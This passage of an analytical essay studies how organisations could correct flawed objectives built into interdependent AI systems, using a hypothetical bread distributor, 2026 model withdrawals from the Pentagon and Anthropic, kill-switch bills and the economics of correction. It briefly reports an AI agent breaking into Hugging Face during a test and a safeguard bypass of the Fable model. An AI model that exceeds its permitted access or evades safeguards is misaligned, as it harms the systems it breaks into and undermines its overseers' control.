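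The distributor can announce a new F without much risk, but announcing a new C, the supplier credit system, is riskier. If bakeries hear that C will be out of service for some weeks, each has a reason to draw its full advance now. If they all do, the money runs out before the replacement starts. The company could prevent this by guaranteeing the advances in writing before the announcement, just as the Federal Reserve's loans reassured the customers of Lehman's brokerage. A guarantee works only if people believe that the guarantor can pay. Argentina's government could not keep its promise of a dollar for every peso.

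### How much four cases can prove

All four cases are famous, which may bias the sample, because large corrections that went smoothly and flaws that nobody tried to correct attract little attention. The conditions also come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, and with so many conditions and so few cases, several explanations fit equally well. For example, the LIBOR and year 2000 corrections both had a substitute and plenty of time, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

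The two halves of Lehman are a slightly better test, because the filing date and the state of the markets were the same for both. But customers' accounts are easier to hand over than derivatives contracts, which may explain part of the difference. Log4j, a case from outside finance, had a free substitute, but nobody had a list of its users or authority over them. The correction was left unfinished, but there was no collapse. Having a list of users and authority over them may do more to get a correction finished than to prevent a disaster.

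The successful corrections were also easier because they mostly preserved what people already had. A fall in the peso, by contrast, changed what every dollar debtor owed, creating winners and losers. Correcting a flawed objective usually creates winners and losers too. For example, if poor districts are to get 1,000 loaves instead of 800, the distributor will throw away more bread and the bakeries will need more credit.

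None of the four cases involved software that retrains itself. A bond that moved to SOFR stayed there, and a repaired date stayed repaired, but a corrected F can drift back towards 800 loaves. The cases therefore offer no evidence on how hard it would be to keep a correction from undoing itself. Retraining may also help. If O relearns every week, it will drop its 1.25 multiplier without anyone changing it by hand, whereas lawyers had to amend or override the clauses of hundreds of thousands of LIBOR contracts.

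## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice took AI models away from people who were using them. In February the Pentagon gave its staff six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In June an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models within hours. The Pentagon had longer to adjust, but it had built a good deal around Claude, while the newest models were so recent that hardly anyone had built anything around them.

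### Six months to remove Claude

At the start of 2026 Claude was the only advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Staff used it mainly to search and summarise intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It sat on top of existing software and couldn't give commands to weapons, as Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

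The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared. On 27 February, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the department had to replace Claude during a war.

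In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American company. In a memo dated 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products in their work for the Pentagon. Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and only if the unit submitted a plan for managing the risk. An exemption would therefore keep the old system running where no replacement or fallback was ready.

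Some people in the industry expected the work to take much longer. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple. But engineers had to remove Claude from each tool separately, and each replacement needed a security review before it could go on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months at the Pentagon.

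Palantir also runs Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which officers also use to identify targets. Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write some of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks), so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. Elsewhere, developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. An official who called the change wasteful said some staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for searches that Claude had been doing.

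Other staff stalled. Some were still using Claude to create new workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. For anyone who expected a settlement, waiting made sense because rebuilding a workflow and then restoring the old one would take more work. Many LIBOR users had also delayed. The courts left the outcome open until late September. According to MeriTalk, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August over wider federal restrictions, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

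### What the progress figures measured

On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and 33 days after the deadline in the memo, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

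The BBC's sources, however, said that as recently as the week before, the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran. Several said that staff had used Claude through Maven, but it's unclear from the BBC's article, which MyJoyOnline republished, whether that use lasted until the final week. Both accounts could be true if the remaining use was outside Maven, but Michael was wrong if Claude was still working inside Maven in late September. He had an interest in presenting the removal as nearly finished, while the BBC's sources included contractors and former officials who may not have seen the whole department.

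Michael's 90 per cent also has no stated unit, so it could be a share of systems, users or requests. Suppose the distributor ran all six of its systems on one outside model and had moved every system except the forecast, F. Managers could truthfully report that 83 per cent of the systems had moved. But if the supplier withdrew the old model, F would stop, and the other five would fail once they ran out of waiting time. A more useful progress report would count the services that would still fail if the old supplier disappeared that day.

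### Why it took months and not years

If the statement of 5 October is right, the removal took a little over seven months, well short of Saunders's 12 to 18 months. Rival suppliers were ready. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and the Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI. The Pentagon wanted the change and approves systems for its own networks, so it could speed up the approvals, which a hospital that has to wait for an outside regulator couldn't do.

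The old system also kept running while the new ones came in, so the case doesn't show how the department would have coped if Claude had stopped working in February, when the classified networks had no other model. Michael said that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

It's hard to judge how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's model, Grok, much faster than both. In March an IT contractor had called Claude the best and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These are the opinions of men who may have had reasons to prefer one side. Kahn warned that people will go on checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its successor makes different ones, which is a danger even if the new models are better on average. The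 tests of successive OpenAI models showed that a better model can still do reliably worse on particular tasks.

The Pentagon changed suppliers without correcting an objective that several systems shared. Maven still does the same job. If its workflows had favoured speed over accuracy, for example, Palantir could have rebuilt them with the same preference. The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagree about whether there was a flaw to correct, since the Pentagon objected to limits on use that Anthropic considered necessary safeguards. The case is good evidence that a large organisation can replace a deeply embedded model in months when substitutes exist, but much weaker evidence about whether it can change an objective that several systems share.

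### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defence against cyberattacks. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it would disable both models for every customer. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

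The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same weaknesses. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these users were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

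The suspension was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It reached well beyond the people the order named, and American customers lost access too. Britain lost access without warning, according to a legal article on Mondaq. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, Indusface founder Ashish Tandon said that a technology hundreds of millions of people used and "ran in production" had vanished within ninety minutes.

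His description of the speed is more convincing than his description of the dependence. Fable had been public for three days, and Indian companies had only begun to experiment with it. Bove's article and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describe people losing access but mention no service that failed as a result. The note in National Law Review advises companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and code systems that might call either model. It warns especially about software that adopts the newest model automatically, but it does not report any failures. Some may have gone unreported, since companies seldom publicise such problems.

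Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept working, and by 9:59 that evening programs that called Fable or Mythos received an error directing them to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to *Grounded* in the newsletter aicentral. If the distributor had just moved F to Fable, the ordering system could have used old forecasts for three days while engineers tried F on Opus 4.8. The distributor would have been in much more trouble if Anthropic had withdrawn all its models, or if the engineers had spent years tuning F's instructions to Fable.

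In an example from Mondaq's article, an accounting firm that uses an AI agent to take on new clients might tolerate a few days without it, but an outage of weeks or months could be disastrous. The firm probably couldn't recover its losses from the supplier. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and exclude liability for the consequences.

Fable came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained while it was offline. The filter blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic could make the change for every user at once, as OpenAI could when it restored the earlier GPT-4o, and the side effect reached every user too.

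| | The Pentagon and Claude | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | More than a year | Three days |
| Notice | Six months | None |
| Substitutes | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Opus 4.8 and rival models |
| Result | Officially removed after about seven months | Restored after about 18 days |
| Reported harm | Lost agents and workflows, some manual work | Lost access |

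Neither case shows what happens when a model that organisations have relied on for years is withdrawn without notice, which would be the hardest test of a fallback.

### Proposals for emergency shutdown powers

The June order relied on export-control powers, and members of Congress have since proposed powers designed for stopping dangerous AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to stop those systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown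 or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. An operator that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill might not cover that incident, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

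The AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the kill switch with AI companies. On 16 September its sponsor, Senator John Kennedy, asked the Senate to pass it by a fast-track procedure that a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could apply to search engines and software that checks drug prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

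The two bills differ in who decides when to shut down a model. A company loses revenue when it shuts down its own model, so it may wait too long, while a government department doesn't lose that revenue and may act too soon, as Anthropic says happened in June. A third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Pausing development would usually disrupt customers less than withdrawing a model they already use.

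The British government rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones that would have added a kill switch to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, the government's reasons were that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking a model there wouldn't stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. The second point is correct, but a shutdown could still protect a British hospital from a system that was attacking it. The June suspension also shows that a government can turn off some AI quickly when it has authority over the supplier. Britain has less of that authority because most leading suppliers are American.

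The executive objects that a large organisation may run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure. Shutting everything down to stop one agent would halt the business and could do more damage than the incident. The executive would rather be able to revoke one agent's passwords and access while the rest keeps working. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio similarly warns, in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that workflows could stop overnight. Both work for companies that sell software to businesses, but their reasoning is sound for a shutdown that covers everything.

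The argument is weaker for a narrower shutdown. Anthropic's customers lost two models in June and kept the others, and the Kill Switch Act would allow a slowdown as well as a shutdown. The harm from a shutdown must also be weighed against the harm from the incident. Stopping the distributor's six systems for a week to prevent some wasted milk would make no sense. If an attacker had taken control of them and was emptying the company's accounts, managers might gladly accept a week of manual orders.

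Mondaq describes a proposed British amendment, which it credits to an MP, that would let the government shut down a compromised AI system or the whole data centre running it. Closing the data centre would also stop every unrelated service there, so a legal power to stop one system would help little if the only way to stop it were to close the whole site.

A shutdown power also doesn't create a fallback. The Kill Switch Act requires developers and operators to be able to stop their systems, but customers have to find out for themselves whether they can manage without them. Mondaq's article argues that some British firms already have a duty to check this, because operational resilience rules require them to prepare for foreseeable disruptions and the June suspension made a sudden loss of AI foreseeable.

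### How dependent companies are

Few companies seem ready to stop their own agents. A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks found that 79 per cent of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks had predicted 60 per cent. The figure comes from a company that sells security products, and it doesn't show whether the organisations could keep working after they had stopped the agent, since they might not have the staff to do its work.

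The index of agents by Staufer and colleagues suggests that dependence is concentrated on a few suppliers. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same frontier models because they have less money to spread among several. This is plausible, but it is an expert's impression rather than a count.

Figures on how many companies use AI don't measure how much those companies depend on it. A company that drafts emails with a chatbot and one that orders all its bread with F would each count as one user, though only the second would have empty shelves if the model disappeared. To measure dependence, a survey would need to collect the waiting time, replacement time and underlying model for each important process. The distributor could provide this information for six systems in a few weeks. Answers from across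 the economy would show how many companies one supplier could stop on the same day, and for how long.

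## Deciding whether correction has become too costly

A company that knows how long each service can last without its supplier knows what a correction would disrupt, but it still has to decide whether to go ahead. People who call a correction impossible may mean that the systems can't be replaced in any workable order, that too many systems would have to stop at once, that nobody can run the fallback, or that correcting the flaw would cost more than leaving it. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others.

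### Four limits

| Limit | What to measure | At the distributor | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order of replacement | Cycles in the dependency map, and how long each link can stay cut | Four systems in a cycle | A fixed price list for 155 days |
| Batches too large to survive | The largest share that can be out at once, and the smallest batch the map allows | About 15 per cent of the group's depots can be out | Batches of a tenth, or more spare capacity |
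| No one able to run a fallback | How many staff pass an unaided trial, and how much they can handle | 120 orders a day, when the minimum is 300 | 15 days of retraining |
| Cost above the harm avoided | The cost of correcting, the yearly harm, and how fast each grows | Missing loaves, wasted bread and engineers' time | A cheaper method, or someone else to pay |

The limits can together prevent a correction that each alone would allow. Suppose 300 of the group's 1,000 depots share data so closely that engineers have to replace their forecasters together, but the group can lose only 150 depots at a time. The engineers then can't make the correction until they find a way to run the 300 depots as two separate halves for a few months.

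A company can usually pay to get around the limits on order, batch size and staff. It may have to give up some special offers to keep its price list fixed, pay for spare capacity, and pay clerks while they train. Once managers add these costs to the cost of the correction, most claims that it is impossible become claims that it is too expensive.

This doesn't work when somebody else chooses the date. In the network model, engineers can replace any working pair of networks in small enough batches, but when a supplier withdraws a model, everything that runs on it stops at once. Retraining doesn't help either if it takes longer than the bakeries can wait. A general figure can't replace a test of the company's own staff, because the claimed skill threshold at an AI ability of 0.85 comes from one simulated workforce.

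### When the cost outgrows the harm

Suppose a flaw shared by many companies' systems does $2 billion of harm a year until somebody corrects it. Economists value such a stream of future harm as the sum that, invested today, would pay out the same amount every year. At 4 per cent interest, that sum is $50 billion. Correcting the flaw would cost $5 billion now, but the cost rises by 40 per cent a year as more systems come to rely on the flawed ones. After t years it is 5 × 1.4^t billion dollars, which passes $50 billion after 6.8 years, and from then on correcting the flaw costs more than leaving it in place.

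Now suppose the yearly harm also grows by 40 per cent. The correction costs 2.5 times the yearly harm this year. Next year it costs $7 billion and the harm is $2.8 billion, so the ratio is the same, as it will be in every later year. Correcting always avoids at least 25 years of harm at the current rate, so it remains worthwhile even as its cost rises. Correction can reach a point where it is no longer worthwhile only if its cost grows faster than the harm.

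In general, the two cross after T years:

T = ln(H / (rC)) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

H is the yearly harm today, C is the cost of correcting today, r is the discount rate, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of the cost and the harm. The formula assumes the harm stops growing on the day of the decision. If the harm would keep growing after that, the crossing comes later.

| Growth in cost | Growth in harm | Discount rate | Crossing after |
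|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 4% | 6.8 years |
| 40% | None | 2% | 8.9 years |
| 40% | None | 7% | 5.2 years |
| 10% | None | 4% | 24.2 years |
| 40% | 20% | 4% | 14.9 years |
| 40% | 40% | 4% | Never |

All these growth rates are invented, and the date depends more on them than on the discount rate. Kim's counts of code changes come closest to a real measurement. They show that heavily adapted programs took far more rewriting than simple ones, but they compare different programs and don't measure how fast the work on any one program grows.

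An assessor can still ask what makes the harm and the cost of correction grow. If the distributor's forecast, F, spreads to new poor districts, each district adds both a bread shortage and work for whoever corrects F, so harm and cost grow together. If the tax estimate starts reading F's output, correction becomes harder but hunger doesn't increase. Patches widen the gap between harm and cost the most because, as with the milk forecasts, each one reduces the harm and raises the cost of the eventual correction. A set of systems that people have patched for years is therefore the most likely place to find an economic threshold, though by then the patches may have removed much of the reason to correct it.

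The cost of correction is also unlikely to rise by 40 per cent a year forever, because at some price the companies could build a complete second set of systems and move their customers across. If that price is $30 billion, the cost reaches it after a little over five years and stops rising, so it never exceeds the $50 billion of harm.

Even when correction would cost more than the harm it removes, that does not by itself put the system past the correction threshold this argument describes. Someone who spent $55 billion to remove $50 billion of harm would waste $5 billion, but the services might run throughout. The economic limit becomes a threshold of collapse only if most of the cost comes from services failing.

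### Acting before the flaw is certain

Engineers often only suspect a flaw, and managers may reasonably want proof before they spend $5 billion. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines a similar choice in economics, whether to develop land when the development can't be undone. An owner who leaves a valley alone can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. If better information is on its way, preserving the valley has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

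The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. For a flawed objective, the commitment is letting more systems adapt to it. Correcting early keeps more choices open, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

The same reasoning can favour waiting. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, and money spent on repairing a sound system can't be recovered. In a 1994 book on business investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued that a company may do better to postpone a project that already looks profitable if it can't get its money back.

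The choice therefore depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose the companies will know in five years whether the $2 billion flaw is real. They could correct it now, or wait. They could also pay $0.3 billion a year to hold the cost of a later correction at $5 billion, for example by keeping clerks in practice, maintaining a fallback and refusing to let new systems rely on the suspect one. The table gives each cost in today's money:

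| Choice | If the flaw is real | If it isn't | Cheapest when the chance of a flaw is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion | Above 28% |
| Wait, then correct if necessary | $31.0 billion | Nothing | Below 7% |
| Pay to keep correction cheap, then correct if necessary | $14.3 billion | $1.3 billion | Between 7% and 28% |

Waiting is expensive because the companies suffer five years of harm, worth $8.9 billion, and then pay $26.9 billion for the correction, worth $22.1 billion today. The rising cost justifies acting on weaker evidence. If the companies couldn't hold the cost down, they should correct now once the chance of a flaw exceeded 16 per cent, but if it stayed at $5 billion by itself, they could wait until the chance reached 38 per cent.

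Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with Dixit and Pindyck's option value. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how the two are related. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has preserved the choice, while Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from preserving it.

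With a one-in-five chance of a flaw, the companies in the example gain about $3.3 billion from learning whether the flaw exists, because four times in five the evidence spares them a needless correction. But waiting saves them only about $1.1 billion compared with correcting now, because they must spend money to keep the cost of correction down and the harm may continue meanwhile. Quoting the larger figure would exaggerate the case for delay.

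Delay is also justified only if someone learns something from it. The distributor would have learned nothing about the bread shortage from another six years of sales records. Overstocking shops for a few weeks would have settled the question, and the company could have corrected F while the correction was still inexpensive.

### Whether warning signals can show a threshold in advance

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for ways to detect tipping points before a system reaches them. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) wrote that predicting these points is extremely difficult, but they saw growing evidence of general signals that a threshold is near. The best-known signal is slow recovery from small disturbances. A stable system returns to normal quickly, like a ball in a deep bowl. As a tipping point approaches, the bowl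 becomes shallower and the ball takes longer to settle. The system's fluctuations also grow, and each measurement becomes more like the one before it.

The method has worked in a real ecosystem. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. They saw warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

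False alarms are common, though. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that a sensitive alarm gave signals up to 16 days before the tipping point, but with a false-positive rate above 50 per cent. A stricter alarm cut that rate to about 10 per cent and detected up to 65 per cent of the real cases.

Even those figures would be a poor basis for an expensive decision. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 sets of linked systems are close to a threshold. The stricter alarm would catch about 32 of them, but it would also go off for about 95 of the other 950. Only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct, and about a third of the sets close to a threshold would be missed.

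Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never have a tipping point. The strongest experimental support for the signals came from lakes, but O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded that *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, the signals suit cases in which a slow change weakens a system's stability, and there are at least three other kinds of tipping. Withdrawing a model overnight is a sudden shock, so a company shouldn't expect slow recovery to warn of it. The method also needs a long record of frequent measurements, which a system installed last year doesn't have.

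Slow recovery is a sign that a system is about to leave its present state, but a flawed objective is hard to correct because the systems keep returning to it. If engineers raise a forecast by hand and it drifts back to 800 loaves in three weeks, when the same drift took ten weeks three years ago, the other systems are holding the flaw in place more firmly. Engineers could test for this by making a small change in one district every year and timing how long it takes to disappear. Nobody seems to have used such a test to measure how firmly a flaw is embedded, and it would not measure the cost of correction.

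*Just Before Collapse* (Kloor, 2009) quotes another suggestion from Scheffer and colleagues, that people may discover where the thresholds are if they can watch transitions happen repeatedly. Companies can't watch their own systems collapse many times, but they can cause small, safe failures.

### Disconnection drills

In a disconnection drill, people switch off something they depend on, at a time they choose, to find out what happens. For example, Netflix engineers built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to respond. Grid operators test whether certain power stations can start without outside electricity, an ability that might have shortened Italy's 2003 blackout.

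The financial sector also rehearses failures, mostly through simulations. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* describes a 2024 exercise on an infrastructure failure that would require the whole British financial sector to shut down and restart. The announcement gives no results, and a simulated shutdown doesn't show whether a particular computer will start again.

Regulators began to include AI in such exercises in 2026, but they concentrated on attacks and market behaviour:

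- In April, CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reported that the Bank was running simulations of AI risks, with a focus on trading agents that all sell at once.
- In May, the G7's finance authorities rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack across all seven countries, according to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026).
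- In October, a British industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud computing provider. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) adds that the authorities planned a December exercise on simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI, and that the Bank's 2027 stress test will include a frontier AI scenario.

The cloud exercise comes closest to a disconnection drill, because many firms access their AI models through the same few cloud providers. But according to organisers or press reports, none of these exercises cut firms off from a working model they use.

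The Bank of England is also working with banks on "bare metal" recovery, which uses systems entirely independent of a bank's main computers that can take over if those are compromised. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) quotes the deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, saying that it is no longer enough to assume attackers won't get through. These backup systems would also be useful when correcting a flawed objective, provided they don't have the same flaw.

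Companies have learned more about their dependence on AI from unplanned outages. When Anthropic's Claude suffered a major disruption on 2 June, Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) listed the usual effects: slower software development, silent customer support bots and stalled data processing. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that advises on these problems, gives no count of affected firms. It does suggest a useful measure, the drop in a team's output when its coding assistant stops. If output halves immediately, the team may lack the documentation and knowledge to work without one.

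In early September, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* A company that had planned to switch from one of these suppliers to another might have found both unavailable. But Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC told ITPro that AI still usually speeds up applications and is not a core part of them, so many services could presumably have carried on more slowly. The distributor's ordering system, O, can wait three days, so the distributor would have learned little from an outage of two or three hours.

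A planned drill can last longer than the waiting time. The distributor could run one as follows:

1. Set the minimum service in advance, as a share of the loaves that people want.
2. Disconnect F in one district for a day, then for four days, so that O runs out of waiting time.
3. Count the loaves that reach the shops. Eurasia Review's *When One Technology Provider Fails, How Many Banks Can Still Pay?* proposes a similar measure for banks: the number and value of legitimate payments that still go through, with the usual safeguards on.
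4. Reconnect F and time the return to normal.
5. Record what it cost to cover the gap, and repeat the drill every year, including once in a busy week.

Repeating the drill every year provides the growth rate missing from the cost calculation. If the estimated cost of replacing F goes from 5 to 7 to 9.8 in three successive years, it is growing by 40 per cent a year. If it goes from 5 to 5.5 to 5.7, the growth is slowing and the cost may never reach a threshold. Three drills are a small sample, and they test only the removal of F. To learn how the other systems would react to a corrected F, engineers still have to run the old and new versions in parallel.

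Few firms seem to test whether they could leave a supplier. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's account of 196 responses from British financial firms, reports that firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested exit plans. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54 per cent of the reported relationships. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the detailed findings come from 105 fuller responses and describe only the firms that took part.

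### Who gains from calling a system irreplaceable

A firm that says its cloud provider is difficult to replace, but has never tried to leave, is giving an opinion. It may be right, but some people who make such claims profit from them. A supplier whose customers believe they can't leave can charge more, and a government may hesitate to restrict it. AIG's counterparties got their money in full because officials believed that letting the insurer fail would be worse.

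Before a sale, the same supplier has the opposite incentive. It may assure a buyer or regulator worried about lock-in that switching will be easy, then argue later that the customer depends too heavily on the system to replace it. Rivals who hope to take over the work also have reason to call a replacement simple. An assessor should therefore ask for the same evidence from anyone who claims that switching is easy or hard.

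This evidence is hard to get because the supplier often holds most of it. In the British survey, 81 per cent of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts for their most important third-party systems. Lewis Silkin reports that only 24 per cent relied on deep technical understanding of third-party systems, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves.

An assessor can ask for specific evidence of each of the four limits. Someone who claims that no order of replacement would work should be able to show the cycle of dependencies and name the link that nobody can cut. Someone making a claim about batches should provide a simulation and its assumptions, and someone making a claim about staff should provide trial results. For cost, the claimant should give today's figure, last year's figure and the harm that the correction would remove. This evidence is worth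 requesting because predictions can be too pessimistic. By the Pentagon's account, it finished removing Claude months sooner than one contractor had predicted. The contractor may have assumed that approvals would take as long as usual.

A claim that correction costs too much can be true for the person making it but misleading about society as a whole. Suppose the operator of the $2 billion flaw bears only $0.1 billion of the yearly harm, and its customers bear the rest. The flaw costs the operator $2.5 billion in today's money, so the operator would refuse to spend $5 billion on a correction even on the first day, although society would have a net gain of $45 billion. Correction seems too costly from the start only because the operator would pay for it while its customers would get most of the benefit.

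The distributor is in this position, because the company pays for wasted bread while poor districts go without the missing loaves. In environmental economics, *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds that private decision-makers invest more than is best for society when part of the cost falls on the environment. Governments can close the gap by making operators pay for the harm, or by paying for the correction themselves. If the operator had to compensate its customers for the full $2 billion a year, it would want to correct the flaw at once. Customers who pay nothing for a correction may exaggerate the harm, so the $2 billion figure needs checking as well.

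### When accepting a collapse could be right

Suppose engineers have tested every limit and found no way to correct the flaw in stages. Stopping everything at once would cause a collapse that cost $30 billion in lost services before the systems ran again, while leaving the flaw in place would cost $50 billion in today's money. On those figures, people should accept the collapse. But the $30 billion estimate needs a wide margin, because a restart may be harder than expected. If services took twice as long to return, the collapse could cost more than the flaw.

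A slow, staged correction would usually be better than accepting a collapse, if a workable one could be found. A correction that cost $10 billion and left the flaw running for ten more years would come to about $26 billion in today's money, still less than the collapse. Accepting a collapse makes most sense when the flaw can't be left running that long, or when a larger collapse is coming anyway. Argentina's government might have paid less if it had left the dollar peg in early 2001, before it was forced to.

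Money is a poor measure when either side of the comparison includes deaths or permanent losses. It is still useful to consider option value, the benefit of keeping later choices open, because people who recover from a collapse can choose differently afterwards. If the flaw threatens something they could never get back, accepting even a very damaging collapse to correct it may be the more cautious choice. If the collapse itself might be permanent, it is more cautious to live with the flaw while engineers look for another way to correct it. The operator shouldn't make the decision alone, since other people would lose the services.

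The distributor's flaw is not nearly serious enough to justify switching off all six systems. Doing so for two weeks would leave a poor district 2,000 loaves short, if nothing replaced them. Raising the forecast by 2 per cent a week would leave it about 1,070 loaves short in total before the shortage ended. A one-week shutdown would leave that district short by about the same amount as raising the forecast, but every other district would also lose a week's bread.
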